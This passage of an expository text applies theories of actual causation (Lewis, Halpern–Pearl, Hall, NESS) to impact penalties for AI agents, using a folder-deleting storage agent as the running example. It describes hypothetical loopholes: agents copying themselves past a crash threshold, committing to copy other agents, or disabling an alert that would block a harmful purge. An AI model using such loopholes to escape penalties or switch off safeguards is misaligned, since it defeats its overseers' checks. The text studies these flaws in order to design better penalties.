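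If a server crashes only when at least sixty agents load it, and exactly sixty do, the crash depends on each of them and each receives the full penalty. If one more joins, the crash no longer depends on any single agent, so none of the 61 is penalized. An agent that can copy itself could therefore eliminate the penalty by making the overload worse. Treating the copies as a single agent restores the penalty, but someone then has to decide which agents belong together and, if they have different owners, how to divide responsibility for the crash among them.

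### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

People usually have no doubt that the agent, not the clean-up job, caused the loss in the preemption case. Philosophers have tried to find a rule that yields this judgment, and whether each attempt succeeds depends on how the backup cause fails to produce the loss.

In early preemption, the backup stops before the effect occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first pulls her trigger, and the second, seeing this, does not fire. In late preemption, the backup fails only because the effect has already occurred. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. The clean-up job is like Billy's rock, because it runs at 03:00 as planned but there is no folder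 left to remove.

Trumping is a stranger case, which Lewis credits to Jonathan Schaffer. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same time, and the soldiers advance. They would have obeyed either officer alone, but when both give orders they obey the higher-ranking one, so they advance because of the major. This can be true even if nothing interrupted the effect of the sergeant's order. Lewis allows that hearing the major may block the sergeant's order somewhere in a soldier's brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Philosophers still dispute whether trumping is a kind of preemption.

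A storage system could work in the same way. Suppose that it collects orders during the night and at 04:00 carries out whichever one arrived first. The agent sends "delete" at 02:00 and the clean-up job sends "delete" at 03:00. If G is the agent's order, M is the job's order and O is what happens to the folder, then

O = G if the agent sends an order, and O = M otherwise

The system would have deleted the folder at 04:00 even without the agent's order, so the agent's but-for penalty is zero at every hour of the night.

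### Chains of dependence

Lewis's causal chains, in which each event depends on the one before, correctly link the first assassin to the death. By the time her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet's flight. That flight depends on her taking aim, which completes the chain.

For a storage version, suppose that the agent's command only moves the folder to the trash, which empties at 02:30. At 02:15 the clean-up software checks for pending deletions and cancels its own job if there is one. The equations are then

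AD = A  
CD = C and not A  
L = AD or CD

These equations differ from the earlier set only in that the job now responds to the command instead of the removal. If we set AD to 0 and leave A at 1, as if the trash had failed to empty, CD stays at 0 and L becomes 0. The loss depends on the removal and the removal depends on the command, so the command is a cause of the loss.

Late preemption defeats this method. In the original equations, setting AD to 0 makes CD equal 1, and the folder is lost anyway. If an engineer had restored the folder at 02:45, the job would then have removed it. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, make the same point about signals that travel to a neuron at different speeds. If the faster signal had been stopped at any point on its way, the slower one would still have made the neuron fire.

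The chain rule can also count something as a cause when it plainly is not. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* takes an example from Hartry Field in which Billy puts a bomb under Suzy's desk, and Suzy notices it and takes cover. The bomb caused her to take cover, and taking cover caused her to survive, so by the chain rule Billy's bomb caused her survival. By the same reasoning, an agent that schedules a purge helps to cause a folder's survival if an employee notices the purge and cancels it. A designer who used this rule to reward agents for the good outcomes they cause would therefore reward them for creating threats that other people avert.

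Lewis accepted this kind of conclusion, though he admitted some ambivalence. He thought historians trace causal chains in this way, and that people resist the conclusion because they confuse what bombs generally do with what this bomb did.

Lewis once tried to handle late preemption by looking at the process itself. Suzy's throw and the flight of her rock are almost the same as they would have been with Billy absent, and had he been absent, the shattering would have depended on her throw. Lewis concluded that her throw should count as a cause in both cases. In the storage example, this means comparing the deletion with an otherwise identical one on a night with no clean-up job, when L clearly depends on A. Lewis later gave up the idea, partly because of trumping. The sergeant's shout reaches the soldiers just as it would have if the major had been silent, so the sergeant would count as a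 cause too.

### "That very loss, at 02:00"

Another repair is to describe the effect more precisely. If the agent had not acted, the folder would have been lost to the clean-up job at 03:00. If that would have been a different loss, then the actual loss at 02:00 depends on the agent and not on the clean-up job.

Sometimes people do think this way. Lewis mentions Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually if he had not been hanged, but would have died a different death. More often people allow that the same event could have happened at another time. Lewis (2004), in the longer version of *Causation as Influence*, says that he moved a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very event to take place.

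On L. A. Paul's proposal, c is a cause of e if, without c, e would not have happened at all or would have happened later. This avoids the need to decide when two events are the same. Lewis wanted to count c as a cause also if, without c, e would have happened earlier or in a different manner.

All these versions admit too many causes. If a poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects when he dies, and so counts as a cause of his death. If an employee's search slowed the disk and the folder disappeared two milliseconds late, the employee helped cause the loss. An impact penalty built on this rule would penalize an agent for almost everything that happened after it acted, since nearly every later event would have happened at a slightly different time without it. Lewis replies that people can ignore negligible differences. But the genuine cause may itself make only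 a tiny difference, as when Suzy's rock arrives just ahead of Billy's.

Collins and colleagues describe a case in which the cause makes no difference to when or how the effect occurs. The faster of two signals slightly delays the other, which would otherwise have arrived at exactly the same moment. Similarly, suppose the agent's command locks the file index and so delays a competing command that would otherwise have removed the folder at the same instant and in the same way. The agent caused the loss, but the time and manner of the loss do not depend on whether it acted. Describing the loss exactly also doesn't help in cases of overdetermination where the two commands would have identical results.

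### Causation as influence

By 2000 Lewis was asking what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different, not only what would have happened without it. He calls a slightly different version of an event, or a similar event in its place, an *alteration*. Event c influences event e if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of c would have led to alterations of e that are not all the same. Event c causes event e if a chain of influence leads from c to e. Lewis compares checking for influence to exploring an unfamiliar machine by wiggling one part and watching which other parts move.

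In the original preemption case, if the agent had sent its command at 02:10, the folder would have disappeared at 02:10. Rescheduling the job to 03:10 would have changed nothing, so the agent influenced the loss and the job did not. The rule also handles trumping. If the agent had ordered the storage system to archive the folder, the system would have done so at 04:00, whereas changing the job's order to "archive" would have made no difference.

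These results depend on which alterations count as not too distant. If the job had been due at 01:30, it would have removed the folder before the agent could. Only the agent influences the loss if we consider alterations of up to an hour, but the job does too if we consider alterations of two hours. Lewis gives no measure of distance, so a designer would have to choose one.

Collins credits Jacob Rosen with a version of trumping that is a counterexample to the rule. In Schaffer's original example, the first spell cast on a given day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. In Rosen's version, Merlin knows only that spell and can cast it only at noon. No available alteration of his act would have changed what happened at midnight, yet his spell turned the prince into a frog.

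This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because a software command may have few options or none. If the agent could send only "delete", and only at 02:00, it would have no influence on what the system did at 04:00. An agent penalized for its influence would have a reason to choose tools with as few settings as possible.

Michael Strevens devised another case in which a cause has no influence on its effect. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims directly at it, while Sylvie, who never misses, aims so that her ball will ricochet twice and then hit it. The balls collide in mid-air and exchange paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar and Bruno's follows the ricochet path. If Sylvie had slightly changed her shot, for example by firing a moment earlier or in a slightly different direction, the balls would not have collided, and Bruno's would have broken the jar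 at the same time and in the same way.

Sungho Choi replied that a chain of influence still connects Sylvie's shot to the shattering. Her shot influenced the condition of her ball just before the collision, and a change to the ball's shape at that point would have altered how the jar broke. So Sylvie may still count as a cause. But almost any change to Bruno's shot would have altered the shattering directly. If influence comes in degrees, as Lewis thought, Bruno was probably more of a cause than Sylvie, even though his ball never touched the jar.

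The rule also counts as causes some of the events that were a problem for the exact-description approach. In Jonathan Bennett's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but people do not ordinarily say it caused the fire.

In the threshold case, the verdict depends on when the agents join. If they join one at a time, the server crashes when the sixtieth joins. Without any one of the first sixty, it would have crashed slightly later, so those sixty influence the crash and the other forty do not. If all hundred join at the same instant, no small change to one agent's load would affect the crash, so by this rule none of them caused it.

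Lewis himself had to supplement his treatment of trumping after Simon Keller objected to it. Suppose the sergeant is better placed to see danger, and he and the major both shout "Retreat!" The soldiers take the sergeant's order as a warning and retreat because of it. Had he shouted anything else, they would have obeyed the major and retreated anyway. Lewis replied that we should consider changes to the sergeant's order while holding fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey him.

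*Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* (Yablo 2000) makes holding things fixed the main idea. In its example, two bowlers called Hit and Miss both roll balls at a pin, and Hit's heavier ball knocks Miss's off course. Without Hit's throw, Miss's ball would have knocked the pin down, but if we hold fixed that Miss's ball never reached the pin, the pin would have stayed up. In the original storage equations, we can hold CD at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0, which gives L = (0 or 0) = 0, so the loss depends on the agent's command when CD is held fixed.

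The difficulty is deciding which facts we may hold fixed. Collins points out that for any two events that occurred, it is true that either both occurred or neither did. If we hold that fact fixed, each event depends on the other, so the loss of the folder would depend on a leaf falling outside the building. Yablo excludes such facts as unnatural without fully explaining what makes a fact natural, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definitions hold fixed only variables in the causal model.

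## The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern set out a third version, which he calls the modified definition. Like Yablo's proposal, all three count an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it when we hold certain other things fixed. But the Halpern–Pearl definitions require those things to be variables in a structural causal model, and the modified definition lets us hold a variable only at its actual value.

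### The modified definition

The candidate cause can be a single event, such as the agent's delete command, or several events together, such as the commands of two agents. It is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: If we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, we can change the candidate cause so that the outcome no longer happens.
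- AC3: No smaller part of the candidate cause meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the main condition. If we hold nothing fixed, it is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under this definition. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

In symbols, let M be the model and u the setting of its exogenous variables. X stands for the variables in the candidate cause, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. The expression [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if we intervened to give X the value x′. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if

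AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u)  
AC2: for some set of variables W with actual values w, and some alternative x′, [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ is true in (M, u)  
AC3: no proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

The variables in W are the witness. When a cause consists of several events, each of them is *part of a cause*.

### The deletion and the clean-up job

In the preemption model, AD = A, CD = (C and not AD), and L = (AD or CD). On the night in question A, C, AD and L are all 1, and CD is 0. To test whether A = 1 caused L = 1:

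1. Both events happened, so AC1 holds.
2. Hold CD at its actual value, 0.
3. Set A to 0. Then AD = 0 and L = (0 or 0) = 0, so AC2 holds with CD as the witness.
4. The candidate is a single event, so there is nothing to remove and AC3 holds.

The agent's command is therefore a cause of the loss. Holding CD at 0 represents the fact that the clean-up job did not remove the folder. People would cite the same fact if asked why they blame the agent and not the job.

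To test C = 1, we set C to 0 and look for a witness among the eight subsets of {A, AD, CD}. The actual values of A and AD are both 1, so AD stays at 1 whichever subset we choose, and so does L. The clean-up job is therefore not a cause. It is not part of one either, because any group of changes that saves the folder must change A or AD, and each of those is already a cause by itself, so AC3 excludes the job from any such group.

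When two agents delete the folder at the same moment, L = (A₁ or A₂). If we set A₁ to 0, L stays at 1 whether or not we hold A₂ at its actual value of 1, so the first command is not a cause by itself, and by symmetry neither is the second. If we set both to 0, L becomes 0. The pair is therefore the cause, and each command is part of it. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under his definition.

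In the threshold case, where preventing the server crash requires removing at least 41 of the hundred agents, any 41 of them form a cause. Every agent is therefore part of many causes, though none is a cause by itself.

### What the 2001 and 2005 versions allowed

The 2001 version lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have. To show that the agent caused the loss, we can suppose that no clean-up job was due (C = 0), in which case L depends on A. But we could equally suppose that the agent sent no command. L would then depend on C, so the clean-up job would be a cause too.

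A further condition prevents this. The outcome must still happen when the candidate cause has its actual value and the imagined change is in place, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. To test the job, we set A to 0, keep C at 1 and return CD to its actual value of 0. Then L = 0, so the job fails the condition. The agent passes the corresponding check.

When two agents issue commands simultaneously, setting A₂ to 0 makes L depend on A₁, and setting A₁ to 0 makes L depend on A₂. Each command is therefore a cause by itself, and the 2005 version gives the same result.

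| Version | Values we may give other variables | Agent and clean-up job | Two simultaneous commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any, subject to a check on the remaining variables | Only the agent is a cause | Each is a cause |
| 2005 | Any, subject to a stricter check | Only the agent is a cause | Each is a cause |
| 2015 | Actual values only | Only the agent is a cause | The pair is the cause; each is part of it |

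The 2005 version added a stricter check in response to a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. In the example, the first person loads, the second does not fire, and the third kills the prisoner. Loading the unused gun did not cause the death, but the 2001 version implies that it did.

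The storage system can have the same structure. Suppose that the agent writes a deletion script (S = 1), which runs only if an employee approves it. The employee does not (E = 0), and the clean-up job removes the folder (C = 1):

L = (S and E) or C

Under the 2001 version, we can imagine that the employee approved the script and that no clean-up job was due. L then depends on S, so writing the script caused the loss. The 2005 version requires the loss to happen even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove the clean-up job but leave the script unapproved, the folder survives, so writing the script is no longer a cause. Under the modified definition, we cannot imagine the approval, and no choice of witness makes L depend on S.

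Under the 2001 version, a cause is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed that this was still true of the 2005 revision, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a cause under the revised definition can consist of more than one event.

The 2005 version also counts too many causes. In an example Halpern credits to Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and nobody votes for a third candidate, C. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, A would have had nine votes and C eight. One of B's supporters switching to C would then have produced a tie, so that person's actual vote for B counts as a cause of A's victory. The modified definition avoids this, because none of A's supporters actually switched.

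In another counterexample, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of survival, since it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. This result led Halpern to add considerations of normality to the theory, years before the modified definition. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the assassin's decision together are.

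### Normality

Let R = 1 if the assassin refrains, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 if the victim survives. Then V = (R or B), and all three variables equal 1. The case of the two deleting agents has the same equation, L = (A₁ or A₂), with the same values. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore treat the useless antidote the same way as one of two simultaneous deletions. Yet most people would blame each agent for the loss and give the bodyguard no credit. Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causality than the structural equations.

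Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to the model's variables, and its normality may depend on statistical frequency, a moral or legal rule, or the way a device is supposed to work. Their *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) uses a partial ordering, so some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. Their *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) changes AC2 so that an imagined world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. The antidote makes a difference only in a world with a poisoning. If poisoning is abnormal, that world does not count, so the bodyguard's antidote is not a cause.

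Normality also separates causes from background conditions. A forest fire depends on oxygen as much as on a dropped match, but a world without oxygen is far less normal than ours. In the graded version of the theory, the more normal an event's best witness world is, the more willing people are to call the event a cause.

One could object that whether one event caused another should not depend on anyone's norms. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective, but do not regard this as a problem. On their view, the equations describe objective patterns of dependence, which people can test by intervening. The normality ranking affects only which of those dependencies people call causes, not which counterfactuals are true.

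Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour make a more damaging objection in their review of Halpern's 2016 book, *Actual Causality*. They argue that taking normality into account makes the modified definition give the wrong answer in the case it handles best. To show that the agent caused the loss, we needed a world in which the agent sends no command and the clean-up job is due but leaves the folder alone. In that world a reliable program fails for no reason, which makes it less normal than the actual world. If we exclude it, the agent's command is no longer a cause by itself. The nearest acceptable candidate is the command together with the job's being due, so the job's being due becomes part of the cause even though the job did not delete the folder.

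Halpern discusses this problem using Suzy and Billy's rocks, and replies that a world in which Billy throws and misses need not be so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour answer that Billy's accuracy is the point of the example. They examine several further proposals from Halpern and find that each one fails on this case or needs special assumptions. One proposal is to prefer the witness that requires the fewest interventions. But holding a variable at its actual value counts as an intervention, so this proposal penalizes the step that the modified definition relies on.

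A normality condition would also create bad incentives in an impact penalty. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gardener who always waters her plants. A world where she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so under the original normality condition her watering does not count as a cause of their survival. By the same reasoning, if normality means statistical frequency, an agent that deletes folders every night would make deletion normal and would stop counting as a cause of the losses.

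A designer needs normality less than someone trying to explain how people ordinarily talk about causes. The penalty always concerns the agent's own actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose between a match and the oxygen around it as the cause of a fire. The modified definition without normality is probably the better starting point.

### Finding the causes

To test the clean-up job, we had to consider eight possible witnesses. With n other variables there are 2ⁿ, which is over a billion for n = 30. Checking a proposed witness and alternative value for the candidate is quick, because we run the equations only once, but finding the right proposal can be slow. Halpern proved that checking whether a single event meets the definition is NP-complete. He showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a causal model in which a certain event meets the definition exactly when the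 puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for finding causes would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly too.

If the candidate consists of several events, AC3 also requires showing that no smaller group of them meets the other conditions. The older versions are even harder to check. Even after somebody has proposed the right imagined change, we have to confirm that the outcome still occurs under every combination of variables reset to their actual values, and the number of combinations also grows exponentially.

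The exhaustive procedure from Woydt and colleagues works backwards from the absence of the outcome and tracks the combinations of values that could produce it. Each variable that can affect the outcome may belong to the cause, to the witness or to neither, so the procedure may need on the order of 3ᵃ checks for *a* such variables, or about 4.8 million for 14. In practice, memory was a tighter limit than time. On a machine with 32 GB, the procedure finished for all 390 test models with up to 15 variables but not for models with 16, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store.

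Much larger models can be analysed if their structure is favourable. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) present an algorithm that starts with the variables that directly affect the outcome, finds the changes there that would prevent it, and traces those changes back one step at a time. They prove that the exact form also finds every cause. They tested a faster, approximate form on a model of attackers trying to obtain a computer's master key. With ten attackers the model has 113 variables, and the approximate form found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds. The number of variables somewhat overstates the difficulty, because each cause in this model involves only one or two attackers.

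Reyd and colleagues' tests on 300 small random models, with five to ten variables each, bear more directly on an agent that works from its own world model. When they gave the exact algorithm a causal graph with one false link added per variable, it still found the right causes every time but needed more computation. When they removed up to one true link per variable, it found exactly the right set in only 40% of the models. An agent that overlooks a connection between its actions and the files would therefore miss some of what it caused, however carefully it searched.

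A simpler algorithm from the same paper can run without the equations if it has a way to test whether a given intervention would prevent the outcome and a rough measure of how close each intervention comes to preventing it. Engineers could provide such a test for the folder by rerunning a snapshot, but not for the client's decision to leave.

### Criticisms of the modified definition

Rosenberg and Glymour's main counterexample does not involve normality. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same time. Any one shot would have been enough. For a leader and one henchman, the storage equivalent is a pair of agents in which the second always copies the first:

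A₂ = A₁  
L = A₁ or A₂

If we set A₁ to 0, A₂ also becomes 0 and the folder survives, so the first agent's command is a cause by the but-for test. If we set A₂ to 0, A₁ stays at 1 and the folder is still lost. The pair fails AC3 because the first command alone already qualifies as a cause. The second agent's command is therefore neither a cause nor part of one, although both agents sent the same command at the same moment.

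This verdict can be right for a machine. If one faulty component forces another to fail, an engineer should replace the first. Halpern accepts the verdict, according to the review, but Rosenberg and Glymour call it "a morally intolerable result" in the case of the gang. If the henchman only probably obeys, the probability that he is a cause is still zero, no matter how likely he is to obey.

One possible reply is that the model leaves out something important. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) argues that many published counterexamples describe two different stories at once, and that extra variables can separate them. Suppose we add a variable for whether the first agent removed the folder alone. Its actual value is 0, and if we hold it there and set A₂ to 0, the folder survives, so the second agent is now a cause. This restores the verdict, but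 it also shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of variables.

Sander Beckers objects in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) that the definition also counts too many things as causes. Beckers returns to the unused gun but supposes that the third person fires only because the second does not. In the storage version, the clean-up job runs only if the employee has not approved the agent's script, so C = not E. The script never runs, and the job removes the folder. If the agent had written no script and the employee had given approval, neither the job nor a script would have run, and the folder would have survived. Neither change would have saved the folder by itself, so writing the script and withholding approval together form a cause, and writing the unused script is part of it. The counterexample that defeated the 2001 version therefore returns in a slightly altered form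 if we treat parts of causes as causes.

Beckers prefers a version of the NESS test, under which a cause must be a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. The script needed the employee's approval, which never came, so the script does not belong to any such set.

Beckers's earlier *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) also criticises the way the definitions developed. Each revision began with examples that the previous version got wrong, and Beckers doubts that this method can ever produce a satisfactory account, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Halpern partly concedes the point, writing that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

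A more basic limitation is that Halpern considers only models without feedback loops. Park and colleagues regard this as a serious restriction on the usual framework, along with its difficulty in representing processes that change continuously over time. Without feedback loops, a model of a storage agent and employees who react to each other would need a separate variable for each moment.

### What a penalty would charge

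A penalty based on the modified definition would apply when the agent deletes a folder that the clean-up job was about to remove. Suppose again that clearing the space earns a reward of 0.5 and a loss carries a penalty of 1. The deletion scored 0.5 under the but-for penalty measured at 04:00, but it now scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent leaves the folder alone. The agent also cannot avoid the penalty by scheduling the clean-up job itself and then deleting the folder before the job runs, because the deletion is still a cause when we hold CD at 0.

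This is stricter than the company may want for a folder that was about to disappear anyway, because the definition does not measure how much difference a cause made. A designer who cares about that difference would also need the but-for comparison.

For simultaneous deletions, the outcome depends on whether the penalty covers parts of causes. If it covers only complete causes, two agents that delete the folder together each keep their reward of 3, as they did under the but-for penalty. If it also covers parts, each agent scores 3 − 10 = −7, and neither gains by joining the other. Similarly, when 61 agents overload a server that crashes at 60, any two of them form a cause, so a penalty that covers parts applies to all 61, and adding one more copy no longer removes it. Penalizing every participant in full may be excessive, which is why Halpern and others have also defined degrees of responsibility.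 Penalizing parts of causes also means penalizing the agent for Beckers's unused script.

The designer must also restrict the alternatives that AC2 allows, because the definition lets us replace the agent's action with any other action it could have taken. Suppose the agent does nothing while the clean-up job removes a folder the agent could have rescued. Rescuing the folder would have prevented the loss, so doing nothing was a cause. Similarly, in the sushi restaurant, the agent would have caused the person to eat the dish by not taking it off the belt, which brings back the incentive to interfere. The remedy is to compare the agent's action only with inaction, as the inaction baselines do, while still holding other variables at their actual values.

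An agent can still avoid the penalty for deletions by committing itself to copying another agent's, because it is then in the same position as the obedient henchman. It can also avoid the penalty when another agent contributes more to the harm. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and the fish die if the total reaches 80. Only the first company is a cause, since its 100 kilograms were enough to kill the fish and the other company's 60 were not. Halpern notes that the law would typically consider the second company a contributing cause too. Similarly, an agent that adds 60 units of load to a server already overloaded by another agent would not be penalized.

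The definition does not exclude any of the remote effects. The loss of the contract, the dismissal and the late traffic jam would not have happened but for the deletion, and the definition counts every but-for cause as a cause, with an empty witness. The new penalty therefore still applies to the traffic jam, and it also applies to a deletion that the clean-up job would otherwise have carried out.

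## Causal production and how it differs from dependence

The theories considered so far start from counterfactual dependence and repair it, either with chains of events or by holding variables fixed. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argues that no such repair can fully succeed, because the word "cause" covers two relations: *dependence*, which the but-for test measures, and *production*, in which one event helps to bring about another. Usually both relations hold. On an ordinary night, the agent's deletion produces the loss of the folder, and the loss depends on the deletion.

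In cases of preemption, there can be production without dependence. When the clean-up job is due at 03:00, the deletion still produces the loss, but the folder would have been gone by 04:00 anyway. Hall also describes cases of dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target while Billy, her escort, is hundreds of miles away. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot Suzy down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not help to produce it. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

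The same thing can happen in the storage system. Suppose that the agent turns off an alert at 02:00 because responding to it slows the agent down, and at 02:30 an employee starts a purge of the folder by mistake. The alert would have stopped the purge. Let

- Q = 1 if the agent turns off the alert;
- P = 1 if the employee starts the purge;
- B = 1 if the alert blocks the purge;
- L = 1 if the folder is lost.

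The equations are

B = P and not Q  
L = P and not B

With P = 1 and Q = 1, B = 0 and L = 1. If we set Q to 0, B becomes 1 and L becomes 0, so the loss depends on what the agent did, although the employee's purge removed the folder.

### Hall's argument for two relations

If dependence is enough for causation, three plausible principles about causes fail. One is that a continuous series of events connects a cause to its effect, but no such series runs from Billy's shot to the bombing.

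Another principle is that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. In Hall's story, the enemy pilot was waiting for radio orders, and his base would have told him to attack Suzy. If the base had planned to call him home instead, the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot, yet the shot and Suzy's flight would have been exactly the same.

The remaining principle is transitivity, which means that a cause of a cause is a cause. An alarm clock woke the enemy pilot, which led to Billy's shot. Transitivity and dependence together make the alarm clock a cause of the bombing, just as Lewis's chains made the bomb under Suzy's desk a cause of her survival.

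Hall keeps both the three principles and the claim that dependence is a kind of causation. He concludes that the principles are true of production and false of dependence. He admits that these conflicts do not prove that causation divides into exactly two relations, and treats the division as a working hypothesis. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) goes further and calls the search for *the* causal relation a wild goose chase. On his view, there are many causal relations, and different ones matter for different purposes. A designer could then choose the relation that suits a penalty.

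According to Hall, omissions (failures of events to occur) can be causes only in the sense of dependence. Even in that sense, it is hard to limit which omissions count. Hall's typing depended on no meteorite having just struck his house, and the loss of the folder depends on every engineer who could have restored it and didn't. An agent that does nothing produces no effects, so a penalty based on production never applies to inaction. In the sushi restaurant, such a penalty would give the agent no reason to take the dish off the belt.

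Some philosophers count only some cases of double prevention as causation. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) counts it as causation when it interrupts something that is already preventing the outcome, but not when it blocks something that has not yet started preventing it. On this view, turning off the alert before anyone starts a purge would not count as causing the purge, but removing a lock that is holding back a queued purge would. A penalty based on this distinction would encourage the agent to disable safeguards before they had anything to stop.

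### What production consists in

Process theories explain production in physical terms. As Hitchcock summarises them, Wesley Salmon first held that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A scratch on a moving ball travels with the ball, but a moving shadow can't carry a mark in this way. Salmon later joined Phil Dowe in defining causal processes as those that possess conserved quantities, such as energy. On these theories, one event causes another if a causal process, or a chain of them, connects the two.

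For a storage agent, the process account of causation is too broad, because body heat connects a passing security guard to the server room as electrical signals connect the agent to the disk. It is also too narrow, because no physical process carries the absence of a folder to a client. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) concludes that none of the main accounts of causation, including process theories, provides a complete reductive analysis, though some complement each other.

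Hall's own proposal, which he calls speculative, uses sufficient sets of events. A set of events at one time is *minimally sufficient* for a later event if the laws guarantee the later event when only those events occur, and no smaller set drawn from them would be enough. If there is exactly one such set at each moment, and tracing back through intermediate producers identifies the same events, the members of these sets are the producers. In the alert case, the employee's purge would have removed the folder even if nothing else had been happening, so the set contains the purge and not the agent's action.

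When the clean-up job is due, the agent's command and the job are each sufficient, so there is no unique minimally sufficient set. Hall then compares this night with one on which no job is due, a comparison that Lewis tried and gave up. On that second night, the agent's command belongs to the only minimally sufficient set, so it counts as a producer on both nights. Hall leaves open how similar two processes must be for this comparison to work.

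### The NESS test

Lawyers arrived at a related idea through cases in which two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm. In the 1980s, Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which Beckers favours, for tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Under this test, a cause must be necessary for a set of actual conditions to be sufficient for the outcome, but it need not be necessary for the outcome itself. When two agents delete the folder at once, each command is sufficient by itself, so each is a cause.

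As Halpern pointed out in 2008, the test doesn't define "sufficient". The obvious answer, that a set is sufficient if the outcome follows from it, would let an effect be sufficient for its own cause. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses structural equations instead, and checks sufficiency one equation at a time. C = c *directly* NESS-causes E = e if there is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that

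1. C = c and W = w together guarantee E = e through E's own equation, whatever values the remaining variables take;
2. W = w alone does not guarantee it.

C = c is then a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes connects them.

For the agent and the clean-up job, the equations were AD = A, CD = (C and not AD) and L = (AD or CD). A = 1 guarantees AD = 1, and AD = 1 guarantees L = 1, so the agent's command is a NESS cause. The job's being due is not a NESS cause, since it could lead to the loss only through CD, which is 0 because the agent had already removed the folder. AD = 1 guarantees CD = 0 whatever the value of C.

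Under the test, an agent that always copies another is also a cause, although it is not one under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If A₂ = A₁ and L = (A₁ or A₂), then A₂ = 1 guarantees L = 1 whatever the value of A₁.

However, a NESS chain can pass through something that did not happen, so NESS causation differs from Hall's production. In the alert case, Q = 1 guarantees B = 0. B = 0 and P = 1 together guarantee L = 1, while P = 1 alone does not. Turning off the alert is therefore a NESS cause of the loss. Beckers proves that whenever an outcome depends on an event, the event is a NESS cause of it. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, he describes a widespread consensus that a definition of causation should have this property.

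A penalty cannot use the plain NESS test, because the test can count both an action and its absence as causes of the same outcome. Suppose the agent leaves the folder alone and the job removes it. Then A = 0 guarantees AD = 0, AD = 0 and C = 1 guarantee CD = 1, and CD = 1 guarantees L = 1. Leaving the folder alone is therefore a NESS cause of its loss. The agent would receive the same penalty whatever it did, so the penalty would not deter it.

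Beckers and Joost Vennekens had already proposed fixing this by requiring that some alternative action would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome. This clears the agent that leaves the folder alone, since deleting it would also have been a NESS cause of the loss. But it also clears the agent that deletes the folder just before the job, since leaving it alone would have been a NESS cause too. Beckers and Vennekens defended such verdicts in cases of early preemption by appealing to probabilities, and in 2018 added timing conditions to deal with late preemption.

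Under Beckers's later definition, CNESS, an action is a cause if it is a NESS cause along some path of variables and some alternative action would not have been a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. Deleting the folder leads to the loss through AD, while leaving it alone leads to the loss through AD and CD. Deleting the folder is a cause because leaving it alone would have led to the loss only by the longer path. Leaving the folder alone is not a cause because deleting it would have led to the loss through AD, which is part of the path through AD and CD.

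### Switches

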